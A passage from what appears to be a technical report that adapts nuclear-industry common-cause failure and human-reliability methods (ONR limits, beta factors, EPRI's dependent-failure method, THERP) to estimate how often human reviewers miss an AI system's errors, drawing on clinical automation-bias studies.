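The limit on redundant channels comes from ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), which also requires licensees to justify the lack of diversity if they claim better than 1 in 1,000. The limit exists because the possibility of common-cause failure restricts reliability, however many channels there are. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, explains that redundancy works against independent failures but not against design errors, software errors, bad maintenance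 or a large fire.

ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023) defines the common-cause cut-off as the lowest failure probability a licensee may claim for any single system, typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. A licensee who needs a lower probability must consider adding a different kind of system.

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) sets the other limits. Computer systems are too complex for traditional reliability methods, and their faults are often systematic, so they appear in every copy of a program. A research report published by ONR concluded that no single method can estimate software reliability accurately. ONR considers 1 in 10,000 the lowest figure that current techniques can justify, but would consider a lower one if software engineering advances.

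ONR chose the default of 0.3 so that anyone claiming a failure probability of around 0.1 would clearly have to meet its full requirements for software. Like the tenfold cap on alarm responses, it is a threshold for scrutiny rather than a measured value.

These limits would rarely affect a single person reviewing AI output. The independence product in the running example is 0.002, which is 20 times the 1-in-10,000 limit. The limit on combined claims is more relevant to organisations that combine several AI checkers. Three checkers that each miss 30% of errors would together miss 2.7% if they were independent, but an organisation following ONR's rule could claim no better than about 10%. ONR is concerned that several small credits can add up to an inappropriately large one when nobody can tell whether the programs share faults.

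ONR's approach to diversity is more favourable to human review. If the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one system is computer-based, ONR expects another not to be. A person meets that description, although ONR prefers automatic systems to human action wherever possible.

### When the partners are an AI and a person

Fleming's model is for identical channels. An AI and its reviewer usually fail at different rates, and the model does not specify which rate beta should multiply. Whatever the choice, suppose that a shared event with probability c makes the AI err and the reviewer miss the error, and that the two otherwise fail independently. By the same reasoning as for the valves,

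joint failure probability = c + (a − c)(b − c) / (1 − c)

The choice of rate matters a great deal. With a beta of 0.1, the results for the running example are:

| Rate that beta multiplies | c | Joint failure probability | AI errors missed in 10,000 outputs | Pessimism factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lower rate, min(a, b) | 0.002 | 0.0038 | 38 | 1.9 |
| The geometric mean, √(ab) | 0.0045 | 0.0060 | 60 | 3.0 |
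| The higher rate, max(a, b) | 0.01 | 0.0109 | 109 | 5.5 |

If a beta factor of 0.1 multiplies the lower failure rate, the reviewer is bound to miss 20 of the AI's 200 errors. If it multiplies the higher rate, 100 of the reviewer's 1,000 blind spots coincide with AI errors, which is half of all the errors the AI makes.

Rausand and Lundteigen describe the geometric mean as a way to handle unlike channels, such as two types of gas detector. They warn that it may be unrealistic unless the failure rates are of the same order of magnitude. It can also give an impossible result. If the AI erred in 0.05% of outputs, the shared event would have a probability of 0.07%, which is higher than the AI's total error rate. Using the higher failure rate instead of the geometric mean can cause the same problem. With a beta of 0.3, it gives a shared probability of 0.03 in the running example, although the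 AI errs in 0.02 of outputs.

Using the lower rate never produces this contradiction, so it is the natural default. When the AI is more reliable than the reviewer, this is almost the same as using beta for d in the formula d + (1 − d)b. But the lower rate also gives the least conservative estimate of the three. Matching the 50 missed errors in the earlier table of easy and hard cases would take a beta of about 17%, and matching the 100 missed when the AI's answer also influenced the reviewer would take 45%. SINTEF's highest value, 20%, is high enough for the first case but not the second.

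### Why extra layers cannot remove a shared failure

A beta applied to the AI's error rate can also underestimate shared failures after the model is replaced. If a new model makes half as many errors, the calculated number of shared failures also halves, even if their cause remains. For example, an ambiguous company policy could mislead the new model and the reviewer as often as before.

Eslamimehr (2026) avoids this in *SAGE* by giving the shared event its own probability. SAGE is a proposed set of controls to stop people using generative AI to cause catastrophic harm, including several detectors that screen requests and responses. Eslamimehr calls independence between such layers "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because they may share training data, base models or infrastructure.

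Suppose that an event that degrades all the layers occurs with probability at most γ. When it does not occur, the layers miss independently, with probabilities of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Then

probability that every layer misses ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ε₂…

The proof has two cases. If the shared event occurs, at worst every layer misses, which contributes at most γ. If it does not occur, the layers are independent, so the analyst can multiply their miss rates.

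Additional layers reduce only the second part of the bound. If γ is 0.001 and every layer misses one time in ten, the bound is 0.011 with two layers, 0.002 with three and 0.0011 with four. It stays above 0.001 however many layers are added. To show a joint miss probability below 0.0005, an organisation therefore has to make the shared event rarer, since adding or improving detectors is not enough. Eslamimehr uses this to argue for layers from different vendors, with different training data.

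This is a limit on what an analyst can prove from those assumptions. The real probability could be lower than γ, because some layers might still work during the shared event. But an analyst who wants to claim a lower probability needs evidence about how the layers perform during such an event.

For the AI and reviewer in the running example, a γ of 0.002 gives a bound of 0.0040. A second reviewer with the same miss rate lowers the bound to 0.0022, and a third lowers it to 0.00202. The formula takes γ as an input, which Eslamimehr treats as a quantity to measure through exercises in which testers attack the system or the conditions of use change. Without such measurements, choosing γ is as much a judgement as choosing beta.

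### Whether a hardware checklist suits human review

One objection to borrowing a beta from IEC 61508 is that its checklist leaves out most of what could make a reviewer and an AI fail together. Its questions about people mainly concern those who design, operate and maintain the channels, not a person who is one of the channels. Govardhan Rao also notes that the method has not kept up with emerging technologies such as AI.

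A person and an AI would score misleadingly well on the questions about separation and diversity, because they share no cables or circuit boards and work on different principles. If this put them in the top band, their beta would be 1% or less. In the running example, a beta of 1% raises the number of missed errors only from 20 to 22. But the two could still miss the same errors if they follow the same ambiguous instructions, or if the reviewer reads the AI's persuasive explanation before looking at the source.

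The extended checklist by Govardhan Rao and colleagues does touch on this last problem. One question is whether the connections between channels carry only the information needed for testing or voting. A system in which the reviewer sees the AI's answer first would fail this question, but it is only one of 70.

A more useful starting point is Rausand and Lundteigen's distinction between a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to the same cause. In AI review, the root cause could be an unclear expense policy, and the coupling factor would be that the AI and the reviewer both rely on it. Rewriting the policy or giving the reviewer another source of information should lower the true rate of shared failure, although neither change would necessarily improve a hardware score.

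Even a rough beta is still safer than zero, because leaving out shared causes amounts to claiming that there are none. Similarly, ONR holds that a licensee relying on several weak safety systems should assume common-cause mechanisms are present unless it can clearly establish that they are absent.

That reply is most convincing when there are many safeguards. For Dung and Mai's ten safety techniques, a beta of 1% raises the joint failure probability from one in ten billion to about one in 1,000. Using 3% instead of 1% would make little difference next to that increase. With one AI and one reviewer, the size of beta matters much more. A beta of 1% raises the estimate by only two errors in 10,000 outputs compared with a beta of zero, which is little protection against underestimating joint failure if the reviewer tends to believe what the AI writes.

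## Estimating the dependence instead of assuming it

Analysts can use a beta factor, a floor or a default level of dependence without studying how two particular parties fail together. Critics of these conventions want analysts to do that study. Some would identify the causes that could make both parties fail and estimate how likely each one is. Others would count how often both parties fail on the same cases. The resulting estimate can be lower or higher than the conventional one.

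### EPRI's search for credible causes

EPRI published the final version of its Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms method in November 2025. Its developers wanted to spare analysts the thousands of combinations that can result from assuming complete dependence by default. Analysts also can't start work on these combinations until the plant model is nearly finished, because they extract them from it.

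EPRI's analysts start from the operators' tasks instead. They group actions that could all fail because of one mistaken belief, such as all the actions that support a particular safety function. For each group, they write what Thornsbury and colleagues call a narrative, an account of how a crew could fail at every action in the group. The groups must be independent of one another, for example because a new shift takes over or the crew succeeds at something between them.

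Each group gets its own failure probability. The plant model then treats the group's failure as a single event that defeats every action in it, much as engineers model common-cause failures of equipment. Analysts can set the probability in two ways:

- If the estimated probabilities that the crew misjudges each action are within a factor of ten of one another, they can take the lowest. For the group as a whole, this is the upper Fréchet bound on errors of judgement.
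- Otherwise, they analyse the shared mistake directly, using the same method as for a single action.

If a direct analysis finds no significant shared cause, the analyst then allows for misplaced priorities, where the crew has misread the situation and is working on the wrong problem. Thornsbury and colleagues recommend a probability of 5 in 100,000 if the crew has more than an hour to recover, and 5 in 10,000 if it has less. For the longer period, they take the 1 in 100,000 that EPRI's 2010 guidance gives for low dependence and multiply it by five because it is so uncertain. The value for the shorter period is ten times higher because extra staff, whom analysts normally credit with catching nine in ten such mistakes, may not arrive in time.

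### A worked example

The pumps that circulate water through a reactor have seals that can leak if they lose cooling. Thornsbury and colleagues search one plant's model for operator actions that protect the seals and find seven, including stopping the pumps, starting a spare cooling pump and drawing water from a different tank. The crew has between 10 and 30 minutes for each action.

The estimated probabilities of misjudging these actions range from 0.00014 to 0.027, which is too wide a range to use the lowest without further justification. Thornsbury and colleagues therefore look for shared causes one at a time. No common set of instruments could mislead the crew about all seven actions. Several alarms would alert the crew, and skipping any one step in a procedure would not defeat all seven actions. They find each specific cause negligible or irrelevant. The remaining cause is misplaced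 priorities, with a probability of 0.0005.

The lowest individual estimate would have given 1.4 in 10,000. Thornsbury and colleagues leave the final choice open, but mention a fire at the H.B. Robinson plant during which the crew neglected seal cooling. Gunter, Thornsbury and colleagues adopt the higher figure in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) HRA Dependency Methodology* (2026).

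They also compare EPRI's model with THERP. The seven actions happen so close together in time and place that THERP would assign high or complete dependence, and they calculate joint probabilities of between 0.000465 and 0.017 for different combinations. For two of the least reliable actions, each with a failure probability of 0.035, high dependence gives about 0.018. In EPRI's model, the shared event contributes 0.0005 and separate failures of both actions add at most 0.035 × 0.035, or about 0.0012, so the total is at most about 0.0017. For this pair, looking for causes lowers the estimate about tenfold.

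That reduction depends on whether the search found every important cause. In this example, the search also ended in a recommended default, which EPRI derived from its own earlier judgement about low dependence. A peer review in spring 2026 found no fundamental flaws in the method but produced 11 findings and asked for better documentation of the basis for grouping actions. In July 2026, EPRI's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, a register of new techniques, listed those findings as still being closed.

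EPRI also keeps a floor for unknown causes, though its value is still an assumption. Analysts add it to the model as a single event that can defeat almost any combination of operator actions after an accident begins. This lets them avoid counting the same heart attack once for every accident sequence, which could happen with the older floors.

### Naming causes in AI review

An organisation could use the same approach to ask what might mislead both its AI and its reviewer. Suppose that 30 in every 10,000 expense claims involve an ambiguous clause that both of them misread. In the running example, the shared event then has a probability of 0.003. If the remaining failures are independent, the joint failure probability is

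0.003 + (0.02 − 0.003)(0.1 − 0.003) / (1 − 0.003) = 0.0047

About 47 errors go undetected in 10,000 claims, and rewriting the clause would prevent 30 of them. A beta factor could produce the same total, but the organisation could not use it to work out what to rewrite.

The NRC's newer method also links its values to causes. In Kichline and colleagues' table, the highest screening value is 0.35 for a mistake carried over through a shared procedure, but only 0.02 for effects of a shared location. If these values applied to the reviewer in the running example, a shared procedure would raise the number of missed AI errors from 20 to 83, while a shared location would raise it to 24.

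EPRI's values would be far too low for this purpose. A degree of dependence of 5 in 10,000 would add only about 0.1 errors to the 20 expected under independence. EPRI intended that figure for trained crews with alarms and several ways to diagnose a fault, whereas a reviewer may have only the AI's answer and a source document.

Reviewers also face causes of failure that plant operators do not. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, describes four that arise when safety engineers start from an AI's hazard analysis:

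- The AI's categories narrow the range of hazards that the engineers consider.
- Checking what the AI found takes time away from looking for what it missed.
- Engineers doubt their own judgement about hazards that the AI did not list.
- Managers shorten the schedule because the AI produced its draft in minutes.

Siddique argues that these effects multiply, and that the first three disappear if people complete their own analysis without seeing the AI's. The list is a useful starting point for a narrative, but it contains no measured probabilities. For example, the figure of 60 to 70% of effort going into verification is Siddique's estimate.

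### Measuring dependence with the coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem proposes measuring dependence directly, by comparing a reviewer's performance on two sets of errors:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on independently seeded errors

In this report's terms, that is the conditional miss rate divided by b. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates positive dependence. A ratio below 1 means the reviewer is better at catching the AI's errors than other errors.

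The ratio also equals the real joint failure probability divided by the independence product, so a convention is conservative if its pessimism factor is at least as high as the ratio.

For example, suppose a specialist audits 2,000 outputs and finds 40 AI errors, of which the reviewer missed 10. In a separate test, the reviewer misses 20 of 200 seeded errors. The ratio is 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5, and the joint failure probability is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. Because there are so few errors, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 1.3 to 4.9. If a and b are right, the joint failure probability could be almost 0.01. THERP's high dependence has a pessimism factor of 5.5, which exceeds the whole interval, but moderate dependence has a factor of only 2.3, which does not.

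The joint failure probability is a multiplied by the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer misses, which the audit found to be 25%, so the calculation doesn't require seeded errors. Seeded errors help explain the result, because a careless reviewer misses both kinds, while a reviewer whom the AI misleads misses far more of the AI's own errors. They are also easier to collect, so an organisation might measure the ratio of the two miss rates once and then track b.

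That shortcut assumes the ratio stays constant as the reviewer improves. If b fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the reviewer would miss 25 of the AI's 200 errors if the ratio stayed at 2.5, but 42 if the degree of dependence stayed at one-sixth. Only another audit could show which figure is closer to the truth. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio again whenever the model changes.

Ghanem also recommends a separate ratio for each type of error. The reviewer who misses 50 of the AI's 200 errors might miss 12 of 120 arithmetic slips and 38 of 80 misread clauses. If the reviewer misses 10% of seeded errors of each type, the ratios are 1 for arithmetic and 4.75 for misread clauses. The overall ratio of 2.5 would not show that almost all the dependence is in the misread clauses.

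The ratio also depends on where testers place the seeded errors. In the earlier table of easy and hard cases, the AI's errors fell mostly in the hard ones. The next table compares seeding errors evenly across outputs with seeding them in the same mix of easy and hard cases as the AI's errors.

| Source of dependence | AI errors missed, out of 200 | Ratio with even seeding | Ratio with matched seeding |
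|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared difficulty | 50 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Shared difficulty and the AI's influence | 100 | 5 | 2 |

Matched seeding isolates the AI's influence on the reviewer by removing the effect of shared difficulty. But a matched ratio of 1 does not justify multiplying a by the miss rate from an evenly seeded test. Doing so would predict 20 missed errors when the real number was 50.

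The higher a reviewer's miss rate, the less dependence can increase it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors, which puts b at about 0.7. Since a conditional miss rate cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.4. For such reviewers, the overall miss rate is a bigger problem than dependence.

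Ghanem reports no measurements of the ratio. One of Ghanem's hypotheses is that a reviewer's ratio is higher when they see the AI's verdict before recording their own judgement. Ghanem would consider this refuted if the order made no measurable difference to the ratio.

### R-BED's conditions for credit

Srivastava's R-BED, a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, applies the Fréchet bounds until someone produces evidence of independence, such as separate code, data, suppliers and causes of failure. When two safeguards protect against the most serious harms, Srivastava also calls for testing them with both degraded.

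An organisation can count human review as a safeguard only after measuring it with seeded errors at a realistic workload, against pass marks set beforehand. It must also check how often reviewers approve recommendations known to be wrong, how often they reject correct ones, and whether they can act before harm occurs. A reviewer who cannot block or reverse an action fails the assessment. If the potential harm is serious, a team's measurement of its own reviewers is not enough.

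The test with wrong recommendations comes closer to measuring the conditional miss rate than an ordinary seeded-error test does, because the reviewer sees the error as the AI's advice. But the testers still choose the errors, which may be easier to spot than the ones the AI makes on its own.

With R-BED, an analyst can also measure a safeguard's effect by comparing otherwise identical tests with and without it. In Srivastava's hypothetical example, 12 of 40 failures lead to harm without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it, a 24-fold reduction. The conservative calculation divides the upper confidence limit on the harm rate with the safeguard by the lower limit without it, which gives 0.41, or a reduction of about 2.4-fold. If the safeguard is a reviewer and the failures are the AI's own, this result already reflects any dependence between the reviewer's failures and the AI's.

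Demonstrating full independence is much harder. In the running example, a conditional miss rate of 0.1 or lower would justify the independence product. By Srivastava's figures, it takes 29 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.10. But a reviewer whose true miss rate is 10% has only about a 5% chance of catching 29 of the AI's errors in a row, so even a fully independent reviewer would usually fail this test.

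Putting an upper limit on the conditional miss rate is more attainable. If the reviewer missed 10 of 100 AI errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval would be about 18%. If the AI's error rate a is 0.02, the joint failure probability would then be at most about 0.0035, compared with the upper Fréchet bound of 0.02. Finding 100 AI errors at that rate would require checking about 5,000 outputs.

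Srivastava states that nobody has validated R-BED empirically. Its requirements are sensible ways to prevent unsupported credit, but there is no evidence yet that organisations using it make better decisions.

### Assuming weakly correlated errors

Radpour is more optimistic about combining people and AI. In one laboratory example, the AI looks for hazards the researcher missed. Radpour expects their errors to be only weakly correlated because a language model does not get tired, develop tunnel vision in an emergency or grow used to small safety violations. On this view, a model that spots fewer than 70% of hazards can still make a laboratory safer.

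Weak correlation changes the result only modestly here because both parties miss hazards often. The researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, so a correlation of 0.1 would raise the combined miss rate from 6% to 7.8%. The same correlation would triple the joint failure probability in the running example, where failures are rarer.

Radpour makes an even stronger case for helping a tired researcher on a night shift. The researcher misses 50% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, so both miss 15% if their errors are independent. Even if the researcher also misses every hazard that the AI misses, the combined miss rate is 30%, which is 20 percentage points lower than the researcher's alone.

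These results assume that the researcher acts on every correct warning and keeps looking as carefully as before. If a rested researcher relied entirely on the AI, the combined miss rate would be 30%, worse than the researcher's 20% when working alone. Radpour recognises the danger of uncritical deference, but expects errors to remain largely uncorrelated when the AI serves as an adviser or auditor.

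As support, Radpour cites clinical research in which AI assistance reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is evidence that the combination can work, but not that human and AI errors were independent. The argument also does not transfer easily to a person approving an AI's work, because that person sees the AI's answer before forming a judgement.

### Comparing AI-assisted review with the existing process

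A safety argument can avoid estimating the joint failure probability by claiming only that a new process is no worse than the old one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* does this for a pilot in which an AI model replaced one of the two people who normally score government tenders separately. Tenders have no definitive correct scores, so the researchers measured how often the two reviewers were inconsistent. Across 200 synthetic cases, the rate was 2.8% for the AI and a person, and 3.0% for two people.

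This argument holds only if the existing process is acceptable and inconsistency is a reasonable substitute for error. The second assumption is weak because dependence makes reviewers agree more. Suppose two reviewers each make the wrong yes-or-no decision on 5% of tenders. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of tenders and are both wrong on 0.25%. If they always make the same errors, they are both wrong on 5% but never disagree, so the more dangerous pair would look perfectly consistent.

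The researchers guarded against misleading agreement by not training the AI on past evaluations. But a person and an AI could still misread the same ambiguous scoring rule.

The sample is also small. If each tender counts once, the difference between 2.8% and 3.0% is less than half a case. For six inconsistent cases in 200, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 6%, so the trial is weak evidence that the rate is below the 5% limit.

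A better comparison would be to plant known defects in the synthetic tenders, such as a missing mandatory certificate, and count how often both reviewers in each pair miss them. This would still require no assumption about dependence, and shared errors would count against a pair instead of making it look more consistent.

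## Whether the conventions are conservative for human review of AI output

Most of the conventions take the reviewer miss rate, b, and add an allowance for dependence. If b was measured on different kinds of errors or under different working conditions from those in the actual review, the estimate can be too low even with a generous allowance. The conventions also count only the AI's errors, although a reviewer can introduce others.

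### What the reviewer miss rate has to describe

The upper Fréchet bound, min(a, b), holds only if both rates describe the same cases and the same kind of error. Suppose an AI makes a significant error in 15% of contract summaries. A test team seeds summaries with misspelled names and swapped digits, and reviewers miss 5% of them, so the bound is 0.05. But if the AI's real errors are mostly omitted exceptions, and reviewers miss half of the real errors, the joint failure probability is 0.075. The bound fails because the test team measured b on a different kind of error. Without a miss rate for the AI's real errors, the only upper bound left is a, or 0.15.

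In the running example, the AI errs less often than the reviewer misses errors, so the bound is a and holds even if the estimate of b is poor. Other conventions are more sensitive to errors in b. With b = 0.1, moderate dependence predicts that 46 of the AI's 200 errors get through. If the seeded errors were too easy and the reviewer would miss 30% of errors as hard as the AI's, the prediction rises to 80.

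Organisations may also be tempted to take b from records of how well people did the job before they had AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people behave the same way when they work with AI. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in nine written cases, the first three without AI. In the other six, a model rated the likelihood of three possible causes. For about half of the clinicians, the system withheld predictions likely to be wrong and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

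When the system withheld its prediction and left the decision to clinicians, they failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not favor either choice. Their rate of unnecessary treatment hardly changed. Their unaided record would therefore have understated how often they undertreated patients, even when the AI gave them no wrong advice.

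### Errors that the reviewer introduces

A reviewer who can change the AI's output will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If this happens to a share s of correct outputs, then

final error probability = a × conditional miss rate + (1 − a) × s

If the AI errs with probability a = 0.02 and the reviewer spoils a correct output with probability s = 0.01, the reviewer spoils 98 of the 9,800 correct outputs in every 10,000. If the reviewer also catches none of the AI's errors, 298 outputs end up wrong, compared with 200 for the AI alone, and the final error probability is 0.0298. Complete dependence, the most pessimistic of the conventions, gives only 0.02 because it leaves out the errors the reviewer introduces.

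A reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors removes 100 and adds 98, so the total barely changes. Review reduces the total only if

s < a × (1 − conditional miss rate) / (1 − a)

For a reviewer who misses a quarter of the AI's errors, this limit is about 1.5% when the AI errs in 2% of outputs, but 0.15% when it errs in 0.2%. The same reviewer can therefore improve one model's output and make a better model's output worse.

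Whether these errors belong in a safety argument depends on the claim and on what the reviewer can do. A reviewer who can only approve an expense claim or send it back might delay a valid payment but cannot insert a wrong amount, whereas a lawyer who edits a contract summary can introduce a mistake into it. The rate s is easier to measure than the conditional miss rate because most outputs are correct. If a reviewer handles 300 correct outputs and spoils none, the 95% upper confidence bound on s is about 1%.

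### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Studies of computer prompts in mammography have found that wrong advice can change a reader's judgement. Alberdi, Povyakalo, Strigini and Ayton published an experiment on incorrect prompts in 2004. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises this line of work and reports that incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had read correctly unaided.

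Dratsch and colleagues later had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

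Yang and Park's formula, (conditional miss rate − b) / (1 − b), gives the degree of dependence, d, that such results imply. If the baseline b is taken from readers' accuracy with correct suggestions, d is 0.75 for the inexperienced readers and 0.45 for the very experienced. Both figures are probably too high, because correct suggestions make b lower than it would be for unaided reading.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more realistic trial, with a real AI that seldom erred. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with the AI's prediction displayed and once without, at least four weeks apart, giving 5,264 pairs of readings. Working alone, the pathologists were wrong 16.8% of the time. The AI was wrong in 120 readings, or 2.3%, and the pathologists' final diagnosis was also wrong in 94 of them, so the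 conditional miss rate is 94/120, or 78%. If the failures were independent, we would expect about 20 joint failures with b = 0.168. The implied d is 0.74.

The paired readings show that most of this dependence came from shared difficulty. In 86 of the 120 readings, the pathologist had the wrong diagnosis even without the AI. Shared difficulty alone would give a d of 0.66. The AI's advice increased the dependence somewhat, because pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis in 12 readings and reached a correct one despite the AI's wrong prediction in only 4.

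The 120 readings are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The AI's accuracy on each task implies that it was wrong about only 15 cases, and all eight pathologists read each of them. The conditional miss rate was 46% for telling primary tumours from metastatic ones and 92% for identifying the subtype of a lung cancer, but each figure is based on only three cases.

### Separating shared difficulty from influence

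Campagner and colleagues report seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Their counts allow the same calculation. The table adds the lung pathology trial and lists the studies in order of implied d. Since none of these studies seeded errors, the calculation uses the clinicians' unaided error rate in place of b.

| Task | Unaided error rate, all cases | Unaided error rate where the AI was wrong | Final error rate where the AI was wrong | Implied d | Final error rate where the AI was right |
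|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung pathology | 17% | 72% | 78% | 0.74 | 7% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 41% | 67% | 71% | 0.52 | 17% |
| Small bowel inflammation | 22% | 54% | 61% | 0.49 | 10% |
| Colorectal lesions | 23% | 48% | 58% | 0.46 | 5% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 27% | 43% | 51% | 0.33 | 16% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 17% | 27% | 37% | 0.24 | 10% |
| Knee MRI | 24% | 27% | 34% | 0.13 | 20% |
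| Spinal X-rays | 21% | 22% | 14% | −0.09 | 11% |

The error rate rises from the first column of percentages to the second because of shared difficulty, and it changes from the second to the third after clinicians see the AI's wrong answer. In five of the eight studies, shared difficulty added more to the error rate than seeing the answer did. In the colorectal lesion study, for example, clinicians were wrong about 23% of all cases but 48% of those the AI got wrong, and seeing its answer raised this to 58%.

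Ghanem proposes that reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Clinicians did so in all seven of the studies from Campagner and colleagues, but d still exceeded 0.3 in four of them. Answering first may protect reviewers from the AI's influence, but both can still fail on the same cases because those cases are difficult.

The researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven studies, so the shared difficulty in those studies may partly reflect how they chose the AI's errors. The spinal X-ray and colorectal studies and the lung pathology trial used real AI tools, and their values of d range from −0.09 to 0.74.

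Jabbour and colleagues isolated the AI's influence by comparing clinicians' accuracy on the same kinds of decision with and without its wrong predictions. Accuracy was 62% without the predictions and 50% with them, so d = (0.50 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) = 0.19. Cases that are hard for both clinicians and the AI would add to this dependence. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 for physicians, though the study was too small to test that difference formally.

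Language models can influence physicians in the same way. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. All could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other half.

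The 76.1% is an average over cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice, so calculating d requires an assumption. If both groups did equally well when the advice was sound, and the cases were equally difficult, the whole drop of 14.4 points came from the half of the cases with flawed advice. Accuracy on those cases would then be about 62%, and d about 0.32. The trial's adjusted difference of 18.3 points would give 0.40. The baseline again comes from people with correct advice, which tends to make d too high. But consulting the AI was optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The AI probably influenced those participants more than the average suggests.

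### Why agreement is weak evidence

A reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the AI has reason to feel more confident, but that confidence is misplaced if both have made the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which an AI repeated pathologists' wrong estimates of how much of a sample was tumour. The agreement reinforced the errors, an effect the researchers call false confirmation. Surprisingly, time pressure weakened the effect.

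In the lung pathology trial, pathologists using AI assistance corrected their wrong unaided diagnoses in 477 readings. Only 4 of those corrections were among the 86 readings where the AI was also wrong. Across the whole trial, average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10. Better accuracy justified some of that rise, but higher confidence does not help a reviewer when the AI has made the same mistake.

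Reviewers may also make the same error as an analyst who multiplies a by b. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) recounts a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz of how radiologists combine AI predictions with their own information. The radiologists neglected the statistical dependence between the two, gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and on average did not perform better with them. So people can trust an AI too little overall and still be too reassured when it agrees with them.

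### Which conventions would have been too optimistic

The next table applies the conventions to four of the studies, using each study's unaided error rate as b. It shows how many of every 100 AI errors each convention predicts the clinician would miss. For the beta factors, it treats beta as the degree of dependence, which is close to multiplying beta by the AI's error rate.

| Convention | Lung pathology | Colorectal lesions | Respiratory failure | Spinal X-rays |
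|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tenfold credit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Independence | 17 | 23 | 38 | 21 |
| Beta of 1% | 18 | 24 | 39 | 22 |
| Low dependence | 21 | 27 | 41 | 25 |
| Beta of 10% | 25 | 31 | 44 | 29 |
| Moderate dependence | 29 | 34 | 47 | 32 |
| High dependence | 58 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| Complete dependence | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Observed** | **78** | **58** | **50** | **14** |

A full tenfold credit would have been too optimistic in all four studies and in the other five clinical studies from Campagner and colleagues. Clinicians reduced the number of AI errors by a factor of 1.3 to 3 in eight of the nine studies, and by a factor of about 7 in the spinal X-ray study.

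The tenfold cap would not have corrected this, because it affects only reviewers who miss fewer than 10% of errors, and the unaided error rates in these studies were all 17% or higher.

Beta factors of 1% to 10% and low dependence would also have understated the errors missed in eight of the nine studies. Moderate dependence would have understated them in seven. High dependence would have understated them only slightly, and only in the lung pathology trial and the ECG study.

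The complete-dependence estimate includes every AI error by definition, and none of the eight studies with full counts exceeded the upper Fréchet bound. But neither the estimate nor the bound includes errors that clinicians introduce. In five of those eight studies, the final decisions were wrong more often than the AI alone. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists were wrong in 344 of the 5,144 readings where the AI was right, so s was 6.7%. Adding the 94 joint failures gives 438 wrong diagnoses, or 8.3% of readings, compared with 2.3% for the AI alone.

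These values of s probably overstate how often an ordinary reviewer spoils correct output. The clinicians were making their own diagnoses with AI assistance, and in most of the 344 errors the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI and did not adopt its correct answer. Someone asked only to approve or reject a finished document has fewer opportunities to impose a wrong answer. Even so, assuming complete dependence gives a safe estimate of total error only if s is small enough to ignore, which an organisation has to measure.

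The lung pathology trial also suggests that a second reviewer might add little. On average, more than six of the eight pathologists were wrong about each case that the AI got wrong. Two pathologists picked at random would both be wrong about such a case at least 59% of the time, whereas squaring their unaided error rate would give 2.8%.

All of these results come from medicine, where researchers often choose difficult cases. A clerk comparing an amount with a receipt could have a much lower miss rate and much less dependence. But in the closest study of document review, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted patient messages. Outside medicine, Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Neither result gives a value of d for code or contract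 review, and an analyst should not assume the clinical values apply there.

### Where review works well

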